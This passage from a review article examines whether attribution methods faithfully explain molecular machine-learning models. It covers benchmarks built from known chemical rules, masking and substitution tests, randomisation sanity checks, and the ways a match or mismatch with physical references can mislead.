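| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride, unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.67 | 0.66 |

To find out whether the networks or the attributions were wrong, the team used the misplaced scores to design small edits to molecules. One molecule satisfied the rule about the amine, the ether and the phenyl ring, but had high scores on atoms in other rings. Inserting a carbon between those atoms and the amine left the rule satisfied but lowered the predicted probability of binding from 0.97 to 0.20. For the last rule in the table, changing a high-scoring carbonyl group into a single bond lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.018. The team found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

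They blame the data, because ZINC contains only some of the possible molecules. Even in a balanced dataset, certain fragments therefore tend to appear alongside the required groups, and a network can use those fragments instead.

The edits confirm that the networks had not learned the rules. They are weaker evidence that integrated gradients correctly described what the networks had learned, because small edits can fool many neural networks and the team chose these edits by hand. A fairer test would also include random edits of the same size and an equally thorough search for edits that fool the networks that had high attribution AUCs.

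The team then tried a more realistic rule for ADRB2, a receptor for adrenaline. A molecule counted as a binder if it had a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain leading to a charged nitrogen. The dataset contained 934 binders and 14,290 non-binders. The network separated them perfectly on test molecules, but its attribution AUC was only 0.11, far below chance. The attributions consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen, one of the nine atoms in the pattern. If the nitrogen scores above every irrelevant atom and the other eight relevant atoms score below every irrelevant atom, the AUC is 1/9, or 0.11.

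This network seems to have learned to detect the charged nitrogen, which was apparently enough to separate the two classes in this dataset. When the team edited one binder to break the rule, the predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) reports that models using fingerprints, which are lists of the fragments present in a molecule, have a similar problem to graph networks. Logistic regression and random forests did extremely well at predicting labels that came from invented rules, but their attributions often missed the relevant atoms. Editing molecules with the help of these misplaced attributions again exposed weaknesses in the models.

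### Attribution methods and network designs

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues reused some of these rules to compare attribution methods. For each combination of network design, method and task, they trained 195 versions of the network with different settings and analysed the most accurate tenth, all of which scored above 95%.

CAM and integrated gradients matched the known answers best. Among the network designs, GCN had the highest average scores. The team recommends using CAM with GCN where possible, although this pairing did no better than chance on the X-ray spectra. Most methods did worse on graph attention networks. Results for Graph Nets varied widely, perhaps because information about individual atoms gets mixed into the numbers these networks use to represent the whole molecule.

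The explanations also matched the known answers less well late in training, even when the networks' accuracy on new molecules didn't suffer. One possible reason is that the networks gradually come to rely on other patterns that predict the labels equally well.

When two methods explain the same network, the difference in their scores can't come from the network, but the higher-scoring method isn't necessarily more faithful. The scores measure how closely an explanation matches the intended rule, so if the network uses a shortcut instead, a method can score higher by misdescribing the network. The ranking of methods is therefore convincing only if most of the networks had roughly learned the rules, and McCloskey and colleagues' edits show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this.

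### A property that is an exact sum over atoms

Most predicted properties are numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, so Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023) built a benchmark from the Crippen formula for logP in *Do machines dream of atoms?* The correct answers are the fixed contributions that the formula assigns to about 100 types of atom, distinguished by element and direct neighbours.

The team trained a random forest on the formula's values for 150,000 molecules, using fingerprints as input. To get an atom's attribution, they removed every fragment containing that atom from the fingerprint and recorded the change in the prediction. They then compared the attributions aᵢ with the true contributions bᵢ:

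overlap = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of values are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposite. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.32 for a baseline that gives every atom in a molecule the same score.

Part of the disagreement comes from the attribution method, since removing one atom's fragments also removes information about its neighbours. When the team adjusted the true values to allow for this, the average overlap rose to 0.75, but the baseline also rose, to 0.61. The attributions closed only about a third of the gap between the baseline and perfect agreement both before and after the adjustment, so the rise in overlap overstates the improvement.

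Near-perfect agreement can be misleading. In one molecule, the adjusted overlap was 0.99, but the random forest gave nearly all the fragments around one ring a contribution close to zero. These fragments actually make sizeable positive and negative contributions that mostly cancel, so the totals matched even though the model had not learned the individual contributions.

Another molecule shows that more accurate predictions can come with worse attributions:

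| Training molecules | Error in predicted logP | Adjusted overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.91 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 150,000 | −0.01 | −0.33 |

The model trained on the most data had learned that one ring lowers logP if certain groups are present elsewhere in the molecule, although the Crippen formula has no such long-range effects. Rasmussen and colleagues think the fingerprints cause this, because they record whether a fragment is present but not how often, and different fragments can share an entry. This makes it hard for a model to add up contributions, so it learns correlations between fragments instead.

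A graph network predicted logP more accurately than the random forest, with a typical error of 0.16 instead of 0.75, but its average overlap with the unadjusted contributions was lower, at 0.47. Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because an atom's type depends on its neighbours, so removing one atom also changes the types of the atoms next to it. Even if a network reproduced the formula exactly, masking would give contributions that differ from the formula's atomic values. Applying the same masking to the formula itself would show how high an overlap to expect.

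### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, tested many more explanation methods on 50,000 drug-like molecules. Their seven tasks include detecting a boron atom, counting rings and recognising PAINS, a list of 480 patterns that often cause false positives in drug screening. They focused on GIN, a type of graph network, which had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases) above 92% on every task.

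Their benchmark scores explanations by attribution AUC for molecules that contain the pattern. In molecules without it, no atom should stand out, so the score is the share of these molecules in which no atom is a statistical outlier. The table gives averages over the tasks for some of the methods.

| Method | How it works | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with negative values discarded on the way back | 0.87 | 0.41 |
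| Integrated gradients | Average slope from a baseline to the molecule | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Shapley value sampling | Approximate Shapley values | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Deconvolution | Another modified form of backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | A statistical model of how the prediction depends on the atoms | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | A search for fragments with high Shapley values | 0.74 | 0.94 |
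| GNNExplainer | A learned mask that preserves the prediction | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Methods that were good at finding a pattern often highlighted atoms in molecules that lacked it. Proszewska and colleagues treat this as a failure of the methods, but they also say that the network's output is still more sensitive to some atoms than to others when the pattern is absent. If so, an uneven map may describe the network faithfully. A method that gave every atom the same score would do perfectly on these molecules without describing the network.

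The team checked whether the networks used the intended patterns by replacing the relevant atoms with carbon and comparing the new predictions with the original labels. The F1 score fell from 99.8% to zero for boron, from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole (a double ring common in natural compounds) and from 94.0% to 39.6% for PAINS. The networks clearly depend on the boron atoms and the indole rings. They still recognised many PAINS molecules after the substitution, so they probably use other features as well.

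*PharmacoScore*, a benchmark for cancer drug targets, uses rules closer to real drug design. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction*, Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025) labelled molecules tested on three related proteins, CDK2, CDK4 and CDK6, by whether each molecule fits a pharmacophore. A pharmacophore is a spatial arrangement of features that help a molecule bind, such as aromatic rings and hydrogen-bond donors. The score is the attribution AUC for the atoms in the pharmacophore.

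For CDK2, the six combinations of model and attribution method scored between 0.41 and 0.54, while a baseline that marked every aromatic atom as relevant scored 0.75. The baseline also scored higher for CDK4, with 0.67 against at most 0.53, but for CDK6 the best combination scored 0.69 and the baseline 0.60.

These low scores are not strong evidence against the attribution methods, because the models hadn't learned the pharmacophores. The team made small edits that broke the pharmacophore, such as changing the length of the chain between two rings. On the test set with these edited molecules, the models' AUC for CDK2 fell from 0.83–0.90 to 0.59–0.73. Changing the distance between the rings caused the models to predict wrongly about half the time. A faithful attribution should therefore not have matched the pharmacophore very well.

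The newest of these benchmarks, MolExplain, has nearly 300,000 small molecules and 12 tasks, including atom counts, logP and surface area. Each task comes with a list of the atoms that contribute. *AdapGNN* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to test networks that feed each atom's original features back in at every round of message passing. This is meant to counter oversmoothing, in which the numbers representing different atoms become too similar after several rounds.

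According to the publisher's summary of *AdapGNN* (HEP Journals, 2026), the attribution AUC was above 0.75 on every task with this change and reached 0.995 for counting carbons. Without it, the same types of network sometimes scored near 0.5. This suggests that mixing between atoms can cause poor attributions. However, the change also lowered the prediction error on 10 of the 12 tasks, so the attributions may have improved because the modified networks learned the right rules better.

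In all of these benchmarks, a low score may be due to either the network or the explanation method. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't fully rule out a network that predicts the labels in some other way. They also evaluated only correct predictions, but this helps only a little because shortcuts produce correct predictions too. The hand-built models in *WOMBAT* remove the ambiguity, but a method that works on them may not work on trained networks.

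### Hiding and replacing atoms

Deletion tests do not require a known rule. A researcher hides the atoms with the highest scores and checks whether this changes the prediction more than hiding other atoms does. A substitution test replaces the atoms instead. Both tests measure the model's behaviour, so they can be used on any property. However, a deletion test is circular when the scores are single-atom masking contributions, because those scores were already calculated by deleting atoms.

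The main objection is again that hiding atoms makes the input unrealistic. Rasmussen and colleagues found that hiding a chlorine atom in one molecule raised the graph network's predicted logP by 0.53, which made chlorine appear to lower logP. In the Crippen formula, chlorine raises logP. When the team replaced the chlorine with hydrogen, the prediction fell by 0.68, close to the formula's 0.65. The network had learned the effect of chlorine correctly, and the wrong sign came from masking.

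The cause was the carbon next to the chlorine. In this network, each atom's features include how many hydrogens and how many heavier atoms it is bonded to. After masking, the carbon's features still indicated three heavy neighbours and no hydrogens, although only two heavy neighbours remained in the graph. When the team trained a network without these features, masking the chlorine changed the prediction by −0.61, exactly as replacing it with hydrogen did. Across all molecules, though, the average overlap fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.45, so this fault explains little of the overall disagreement.

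Unrealistic inputs don't always make a network fail. Proszewska and colleagues tested their networks on random combinations of atoms, many of them chemically impossible, and the networks still detected halogens, boron, phosphorus and indole rings almost perfectly. But these are simple patterns, and a network that predicts solubility may respond less predictably to such inputs.

Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, propose replacing the hidden atoms with realistic fragments. A program removes the highlighted fragment, generates several alternatives that fit the rest of the molecule, and averages the model's predictions for the resulting molecules. To generate the alternatives, the team tried CReM, which picks fragments that occur in similar surroundings in a database of known compounds, and DiffLinker, which builds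 new fragments in three dimensions.

To check how well this hides information, they took pairs of molecules that share a substructure but have very different predicted solubilities, and masked everything outside the shared part. If the masking were perfect, the two predictions would be the same.

| Masking | Average difference in predicted log solubility | Pairs it worked on |
| --- | --- | --- |
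| None | 2.81 | 517 |
| Features set to zero | 2.08 | 517 |
| Replacement by DiffLinker | 1.81 | 347 |
| Replacement by CReM | 1.68 | 454 |

These figures are for pairs in which the masked fragment attaches at one point. Setting features to zero leaves the number of hidden atoms and their connections in the graph, so the network can still use them. Replacing the fragment removes more of the original difference, but 60% remains even with CReM. The methods worked on different numbers of pairs, so their results may differ partly because of which pairs each could handle.

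The team then used the three kinds of masking to test explanation methods. For each molecule, they masked the 10% of atoms that a method scored as raising the prediction most and checked whether the prediction fell. They also masked the 10% scored as lowering it most and checked whether it rose. Random scores should be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for solubility.

| Explanation method | Features set to zero | CReM | DiffLinker |
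| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 76% | 63% | 55% |
| Integrated gradients | 77% | 68% | 54% |
| GNNExplainer | 56% | 52% | 52% |
| Gradient alone (saliency) | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| Random | 50% | 49% | 50% |

Both leading methods look much less reliable with realistic replacements. For a model that predicts whether a compound inhibits the liver enzyme CYP3A4, integrated gradients had ranked first with 84%, but its score fell to 56% with CReM replacements, below both Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer. The choice of masking can therefore change which explanation method seems best.

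Janisiów and colleagues suspect that zeroing the features inflates the scores. That seems likely, but the two kinds of masking also measure different things, because zeroing compares a fragment with nothing and replacement compares it with typical alternatives. If a hydroxyl group raises the predicted solubility and the generator often replaces it with an amine, the prediction may hardly change even though the hydroxyl's score was faithful.

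The test is also partly circular, because the scores from the explanation method being tested were used to help choose the test cases. The team discarded replacements if the method scored the new atoms as pushing the prediction even further in the same direction. Random scores stayed at about 50% even with this filter, so the filter alone doesn't produce good results, but it may favour some methods over others.

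### Swapping atoms in an alloy

In *Validating Graph Neural Network Feature Attribution Through Local Perturbations*, Tenorio and Chapman (2026) ran a substitution test on an alloy of cobalt, molybdenum, iron, nickel and copper. They trained graph networks on DFT energies to predict the alloy's enthalpy relative to the separate phases it could decompose into. The output layer gives every atom, bond and angle a positive score, and the scores add up to the prediction after a constant shift. These scores are latent quantities, like those SchNet produces. Tenorio and Chapman deliberately overfit the networks to test whether the scores would still make physical sense.

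As the cobalt content rose, cobalt's share of the total atom score also rose, moving it from second place behind molybdenum to clearly first. Tenorio and Chapman connect this with cobalt's effect on the alloy's stability. But the share adds up the scores of all the cobalt atoms, and the alloys contained 15%, 35% or 55% cobalt, with 55%, 35% or 15% molybdenum respectively. If every atom had received the same score, molybdenum would have had the largest share in the first alloy and cobalt in the last. The average score per atom for each element would be more informative.

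In the swap test, the researchers exchanged one high-scoring cobalt atom with a low-scoring iron or molybdenum atom and recomputed the scores. The changes were largest at the swapped positions and faded within two or three shells of neighbours. The researchers take this to confirm that the scores contain information about the local surroundings. They do, but this is expected because each round of message passing reaches only 3.5 Å. As with the decay of walk scores in PaiNN, the obvious comparison is an untrained copy of the network.

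They also repeated the DFT calculation after the swaps in two of the structures, which is a more demanding test of the physics:

| Swap | DFT enthalpy (eV/atom) | Predicted enthalpy (eV/atom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cobalt with iron | 0.197 → 0.198 | 0.208 → 0.186 |
| Cobalt with molybdenum | −0.707 → −0.707 | −0.707 → −0.693 |

The first change in the predictions is in the wrong direction and about 20 times too large. Both changes are larger than the model's average test error of 0.008 eV/atom, although Tenorio and Chapman describe the predictions as only marginally affected. In this small sample, the network's response to swaps doesn't match DFT. The scores may be faithful to the network, but they shouldn't be used to infer the effect of a single cobalt atom on the alloy.

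### Turning explanations into test cases

McCloskey and colleagues used explanations to decide which edited inputs to try. Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee did something similar in 2021 with the Molecular Transformer, a model that predicts the product of a reaction from its starting materials, with both represented as text. They used integrated gradients to score the parts of the starting materials and traced predictions back to similar reactions in the training data.

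One of their cases was a reaction that attaches an acyl group to a benzene ring, where the groups already on the ring determine the new one's position. The model predicted the right position, but the scores gave little weight to the group responsible. The researchers then tried reactions in which the existing group directs the new one elsewhere, and the model tended to keep predicting the usual position, which dominated the training data. The model could therefore get most such reactions right without learning how existing groups direct the new one.

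This use of explanations is attractive because if the model fails a fair test, the failure is real even if the attribution that suggested the test was unfaithful. An unfaithful attribution may also lead to a useless test, however. If the model passes, it may have learned the right rule, or the attribution may have pointed to the wrong weakness.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If an explanation is faithful to a trained model, destroying what the model has learned should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. In both tests,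 they compared the new explanations with the original ones.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. In the first test, guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random, so it can't explain what a network has learned. It mostly highlighted edges in the image, which an edge detector can find without a trained network.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. After the team randomised the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new scores dropped to almost zero. But when they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation stayed high, and the bird in the picture was still recognisable. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the scores retain some of the input's shape. An attribution for a molecule could look convincing for a similar reason. If it mostly followed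 the elements, it would highlight oxygen and nitrogen, as chemists often expect.

In the B-XAIC table, guided backpropagation, the method that failed on images, has the highest score for finding patterns. It may be more sensitive to the weights in molecular networks than in image networks, or it may highlight unusual atoms and rings whatever the network has learned. Randomising the B-XAIC networks' weights would be an easy way to find out which.

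Passing the tests is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful, because purely random scores would pass too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes this objection and adds that the tests unfairly favor noisy methods. When only the top layers are random, much of the activity in the lower layers is unchanged, so a faithful explanation should stay somewhat similar to the original. A method that preserves this similarity then looks worse than one that adds noise. The objection applies less when every layer is random.

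In related tests on molecular networks, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that attributions for networks with random weights matched the known answers no better than chance on average. The methods therefore don't find the right atoms when the network is untrained. The result doesn't show how much each attribution map changed, because two similar maps can both match the answers only at chance level.

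The researchers also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels and measured whether the attributions got worse along with the predictions. On a GCN trained to detect benzene rings, the attributions and predictions got worse together for CAM but not for gradient times input. Overall, CAM had the highest correlation between attribution quality and prediction quality.

In another experiment, they planted a shortcut. The labels depended only on whether a molecule contained a group P, but a growing share of the molecules with P also contained a second group, Q. The networks became worse at recognising P without Q, which confirmed that they had come to rely on Q. CAM and integrated gradients reflected this most consistently, highlighting both groups. This is one of the better tests of faithfulness on molecules because the right answer comes from a known change in the model's behaviour.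 However, a network might have relied on Q alone, in which case highlighting P as well would be wrong.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) extends the randomisation and deletion tests to graph networks that predict numbers. It applies both tests to integrated gradients and gradient times input, using a weather model's forecasts of Hurricane Laura. The same approach should work for models that predict solubility or energy.

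### Conflicting explanations of the same prediction

In 2024, Hartog and colleagues combined a randomisation test with a comparison of eight explanation methods. Their model predicts toxicity from SMILES, a text code that allows many spellings of the same molecule. The explanations were inconsistent between methods and differed significantly between spellings, and models with random weights showed similar variation. Fragments that experts regard as warning signs of toxicity received about the same importance whether or not the weights were random, so agreement with the experts was not evidence that the model had learned anything about toxicity.

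Closely related methods can also give conflicting results. The two variants of SHAP that gave one ring opposite signs are an extreme case, but Proszewska and colleagues found sharply different maps from similar methods too. Even a single method can give inconsistent results for atoms and bonds. In molecules without the pattern, deconvolution usually produced no outliers among the atoms (a score of 0.79) but often produced them among the bonds (0.38).

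Some of this conflict is harmless. Masking and Shapley values, for example, measure different things, so they can differ and both be correct. But when two methods are meant to measure the same quantity and give it opposite signs, at least one must be wrong.

Rasmussen and colleagues compared the attributions of their random forest with those of their graph network to test whether agreement between explanations is a reason to trust them. Where the two agreed, the random forest's attributions tended to be closer to the Crippen values, with a correlation of 0.56, so agreement was a moderately useful sign that an attribution was physically correct. But the two models had learned from the same data, so they could share a shortcut, and their agreement doesn't show that either attribution is faithful.

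Choosing the explanation that fits the chemistry has the same problem. It would have worked in the chlorine example, because the network had learned that chlorine raises logP, but it would have failed for the ADRB2 network. Suppose a second method had highlighted the benzene ring, the chain and the charged nitrogen, while integrated gradients highlighted only the nitrogen. The second method's map would have matched the binding rule perfectly, but the network still predicted binding with a probability of 0.995 after the rule was broken.

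## What agreement and disagreement show

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful to the model, and the model can be physically correct or incorrect. Comparing the explanation with a physical reference gives only a match or a mismatch, so it can't distinguish all four of these combinations.

Suppose again that every soluble molecule in a training set has both a hydroxyl group and a chlorine atom. A model could fit the data by adding 2 to the predicted log solubility for the hydroxyl group, which is roughly right, or for the chlorine, which is a shortcut. The electrostatic potential is more extreme beside the hydroxyl group than beside the chlorine.

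| Model adds 2 for | Explanation highlights | Faithful? | Comparison with the potential | Tempting conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydroxyl | Hydroxyl | Yes | Match | The model is sound (true) |
| Hydroxyl | Chlorine | No | Mismatch | The model is wrong (false) |
| Chlorine | Chlorine | Yes | Mismatch | The model is wrong (true) |
| Chlorine | Hydroxyl | No | Match | The model is sound (false) |

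The unfaithful explanation of the chlorine model is the hard case because it looks right to a chemist and matches the physics, but hides the shortcut. Replacing the hydroxyl group with hydrogen would reveal the shortcut, since this model's prediction would not change, but few people would try that after a match, and they would be more likely to investigate after a mismatch.

A faithful explanation of a flawed model can still agree with a quantum-chemical calculation. The ADRB2 network relied on a charged nitrogen and did not use the ring or the chain. The electrostatic potential near that nitrogen is probably the most extreme in the molecule, so a faithful attribution would match an electrostatic reference very well.

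### Recognising elements

Many attributions will match the electrostatic potential to some extent even if they reflect only which element each atom is. In a neutral organic molecule, the most extreme potentials are usually near oxygen and nitrogen atoms and the hydrogens attached to them. Graph networks receive each atom's element as an input, so oxygen and nitrogen stand out from the carbon that makes up most of the molecule.

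The table shows an invented molecule with three oxygens and seven carbons. The potential is the largest absolute value near each atom, in kcal/mol.

| Atom | Potential | Score by element only | Score with the oxygens in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbonyl oxygen | 45 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hydroxyl oxygen | 30 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ether oxygen | 15 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Each carbon | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The element-only score correlates with the potential at 0.86. The score with the oxygens in the wrong order still correlates at 0.80, although its correlation among the oxygens alone is −1.

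This may have happened in a study of solubility by Hödl, Kachman and colleagues (2024), *What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?* The team used MegaMolBART, a network trained on molecules written as text, to predict solubility. SHAP gave positive scores to individual oxygen and nitrogen atoms and negative scores to carbon skeletons, which the team reasonably calls sensible. But fine-tuning the main network on solubility barely changed the scores, even though it reduced the average prediction error from 1.05 to 0.60 log units for the version with a linear output layer.

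If the scores hardly change while the error nearly halves, they probably miss much of what the model learned from fine-tuning. The scores could still be correct. The team trained the output layer on solubility even when it didn't fine-tune the rest of the model, so all the versions could have learned that oxygen and nitrogen increase solubility.

A rough calculation shows how much the element problem weakens the evidence. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: either the explanation is faithful and the model uses polarity, or the scores only track elements. A comparison over all atoms gives a match with probability 0.8 if the explanation is faithful and the model uses polarity, and 0.6 if the scores only track elements. After a match, the probability that the explanation is faithful and the model uses polarity is

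0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

which is barely better than the 50% at the start. Now suppose the researcher compares only atoms of the same element, such as oxygens with other oxygens. The probabilities of a match might then be 0.7 and 0.1, which gives

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 88%

These probabilities are invented, but the result depends only on their ratio. The comparison within one element is a better test because scores that only track elements would usually fail it. A mismatch there also lowers the probability further, to 25% instead of 33%.

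Even if a score matches the calculated potentials across atoms of one element, it may reflect only the functional group each atom belongs to. Carbonyl and hydroxyl oxygens, for example, usually have different input features, such as the number of attached hydrogens. A stricter test would compare the same group in different surroundings, such as the carbonyl oxygens of a ketone and an amide. Their potentials differ less, so errors from the choice of conformer or partition matter more.

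These stricter tests also need many molecules, because one molecule rarely contains several copies of the same group. If 100 molecules each have two carbonyl groups, random scores will order about 50 of the pairs correctly, and 60 or more only about 3% of the time.

### Other ways to get a match cheaply

Researchers can make a match more likely by choosing the physical reference after seeing the scores. Suppose a researcher tries five references, each with an independent 10% chance of matching scores that only track elements. At least one will match 41% of the time, and the 88% in the calculation above drops to 71%. Real references are correlated, which reduces the effect, but researchers can usually choose among cutoffs and statistics too.

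Choosing molecules has a similar effect. If a study covers 200 molecules with four fragments each, random scores will rank the fragments perfectly in about eight molecules, enough to fill a figure. FragNet selects in a milder way by including only accurately predicted molecules.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, in which some components of the model's activity correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

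A standard statistical correction removes those correlations. But the paper warns of harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with the result of the same analysis on a random network. The element problem could easily be such a case, since a random network also receives the elements as inputs.

Neighbouring atoms also tend to have similar values, because the potential varies smoothly through space and message passing makes the scores of nearby atoms more alike. A molecule with 12 atoms may therefore provide far fewer than 12 independent data points. With 12 independent atoms, scores unrelated to the potential would have a correlation with it stronger than 0.58 (positive or negative) only 5% of the time. If the atoms instead form three groups of four, with the same values within each group, there are only three data points, and a correlation stronger than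 0.8 occurs by chance about 40% of the time.

Chemists know so many effects that they can explain almost any highlighted atom, as with FragNet's attention weights. For example, each question in *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, describes an observed chemical effect and offers four explanations, all using features visible in the molecule's structure.

*ChemExplain* also gives evidence for expert judgement. For 94.0% of the questions, at least five of eight experts chose the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, without having seen the paper it came from. So chemists largely agree on the main cause of an effect when they have to choose between several. Someone checking an attribution usually has to find only some reason why the highlighted atom might matter, which is easier. Asking chemists to rank the atoms before they see the scores would be a better test.

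### The case for plausibility

There is still a good argument for taking plausibility seriously. A molecule's properties follow from physics, so a model that predicts them accurately for many kinds of molecule probably uses something closely related to that physics. A faithful explanation of such a model should therefore make sense to a chemist, and one that doesn't is suspect.

Wellawatte and colleagues describe a network that predicts how molecules smell. Its explanations recovered several known relationships, such as the link between long carbon chains and a fatty scent. They add that whether an explanation is correct depends strongly on how accurate the model is. Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *When machine learning models learn chemistry I*, likewise found that explanations reflected the real property only when the model was highly accurate.

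However, this argument is about the model, and an accurate model can still have an unfaithful explanation. The argument also relies mostly on the model's accuracy rather than on the comparison with physics. Suppose the model's accuracy and earlier tests of the explanation method make a researcher 90% confident that the explanation is faithful and the model uses polarity. With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a match over all atoms raises that confidence only to 92%.

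High accuracy on a benchmark may also be weaker evidence of what a model has learned than it seems. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, trained a classifier to guess which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a given molecule. The right author was among its top five guesses 60% of the time. They then used only these guesses and a protein's identity to predict whether molecules act on that protein. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.652, almost the same as the 0.656 for a model that used the molecules' structures directly.

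The result shows that a model could perform this well by recognising which chemists work on which proteins, but it does not show that ordinary models do so. The guesses were computed from the structures, and Blevins and Quigley could recover many structural features from them fairly accurately, so the model given only the guesses may also have used some real chemistry.

Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, ran similar tests on five material properties, using guesses about the authors, journal and year of publication. Predictions based on these guesses identified the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar cells with an accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.899 for a model that used the composition directly. Always answering "no" would also be right about 90% of the time, so this result is less striking than it sounds. Jablonka acknowledges that the size of the effect depends on the measure.

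Shortcuts like these would be hard to spot from an explanation. If a model recognises a laboratory's favourite ring system, a faithful attribution will highlight that ring system. The laboratory probably chose it because it binds to the protein, so a medicinal chemist would find the attribution plausible.

Experts catch some errors by looking at explanations. In an example that Blevins and Quigley reproduce, a heatmap showed that an image classifier recognised horses mainly by a photographer's watermark in the corner. McCloskey and colleagues used misplaced attribution scores to find molecules that their networks misclassified. In both cases, an implausible explanation was a useful reason to look further, but this does not mean that a plausible explanation is a reason to stop checking.

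A plausible explanation can also lead to a discovery. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (2018), Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins an amine to an aromatic ring. They ran thousands of reactions with 15 ring compounds, four ligands, three bases and 23 isoxazoles, which are small rings that can interfere with the reaction. The model's inputs were 120 computed descriptors, such as atomic charges and orbital energies from B3LYP calculations.

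To find out which descriptors mattered, the team shuffled the values of each one, retrained the model and measured how much the error rose. Four of the top five described the isoxazole: the energy of its lowest unoccupied orbital, the charges on two of its atoms and a computed NMR shift. These results suggested that isoxazoles that readily accept electrons lower the yield, perhaps by reacting with the palladium.

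The team tested this idea in the laboratory using two isoxazoles with very different NMR shifts. The one with the low shift did not react with a palladium complex, while the one with the high shift reacted within an hour. It also competed about equally with an aromatic bromide for the palladium. The explanation had therefore led to a reaction of palladium with isoxazoles that nobody had reported before.

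In their *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, Chuang and Keiser argued that the original study couldn't distinguish a model trained on chemical descriptors from one trained on random numbers. According to Chemistry World, the random-number model predicted yields almost as well. This is possible because each isoxazole appears in many reactions with the same random numbers, so the model can use them to recognise the isoxazole and learn how it usually affects the yield, without any information about its chemistry.

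The original team, Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, disagreed. In *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”*, they reported that the chemical descriptors gave significantly better predictions for cases unlike the training data. Keiser said in UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* that the random-number result means only that the study hadn't proved the role of chemical features, not that they are irrelevant.

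Whichever side is right about the model, the laboratory results show that some isoxazoles react with palladium, but not that the random forest used this reactivity to predict yields. Ahneman and colleagues themselves advise against drawing direct causal conclusions from the descriptors. Slides from the Keiser Lab sensibly list plausibility ("Does the model make scientific sense?") as the first of several controls.

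### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

When an explanation and a physical reference disagree, the fault may lie in the model, the explanation method, the reference or the mapping between the reference and the explanation's scores. Suppose each of these four has an independent 10% chance of being faulty, and any fault causes a mismatch. A mismatch will then occur 34% of the time, and the model will be at fault in only 29% of those cases.

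Hödl and colleagues' other explanation method, which combines attention weights with gradients, often highlighted features with no obvious link to solubility, such as chlorine atoms on aromatic rings. The team found that part of the problem was the method itself. Internal features that lowered the predicted solubility had zero gradients in the attention layers, so the method gave them no relevance. It therefore couldn't have identified the parts of a molecule that make it less soluble, whatever the model had learned.

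The method also often gave very different scores to symmetric groups in the same molecule. These groups have the same potential, at least on average over the molecule's conformers, so the scores could not have fully matched any physical reference. The team suggests that the model may have trouble reconstructing a molecule's structure from text, in which case the scores could still be faithful to the model.

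Other explanations are incomplete because they cover only the atoms present in the molecule. Lamens and Bajorath point out that a missing feature can also support or oppose a prediction. A model might predict high solubility partly because a molecule has no long hydrocarbon chain, but the map can't show this because the missing chain has no atoms to mark.

The explanation and the reference may also disagree when the model and the explanation are both correct. The reference calculation may have used the wrong protonation state, for example, or the mapping between the two may have mishandled attached hydrogens.

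The model may also use a valid predictor that the reference leaves out, such as how well a molecule packs into its crystal. Or it could recognise carboxylic acids by their hydroxyl oxygen and attribute the whole group's effect to that atom. Its predictions might then be right for every acid, but its scores wouldn't match the potential, which is also strong near the other oxygen.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes this problem in a benchmark where the correct explanation is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The square or the triangle alone is enough for the right prediction in nearly all cases. A network that detects only triangles would therefore be accurate, but the benchmark would mark a faithful explanation of that network as incomplete.

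### Separating the four cases

Changing the molecule can resolve much of this ambiguity. Janssen and colleagues use matched molecular pairs, which are two molecules that differ only in one small part. They add up the attributions aᵢ over that part in each molecule and take the difference:

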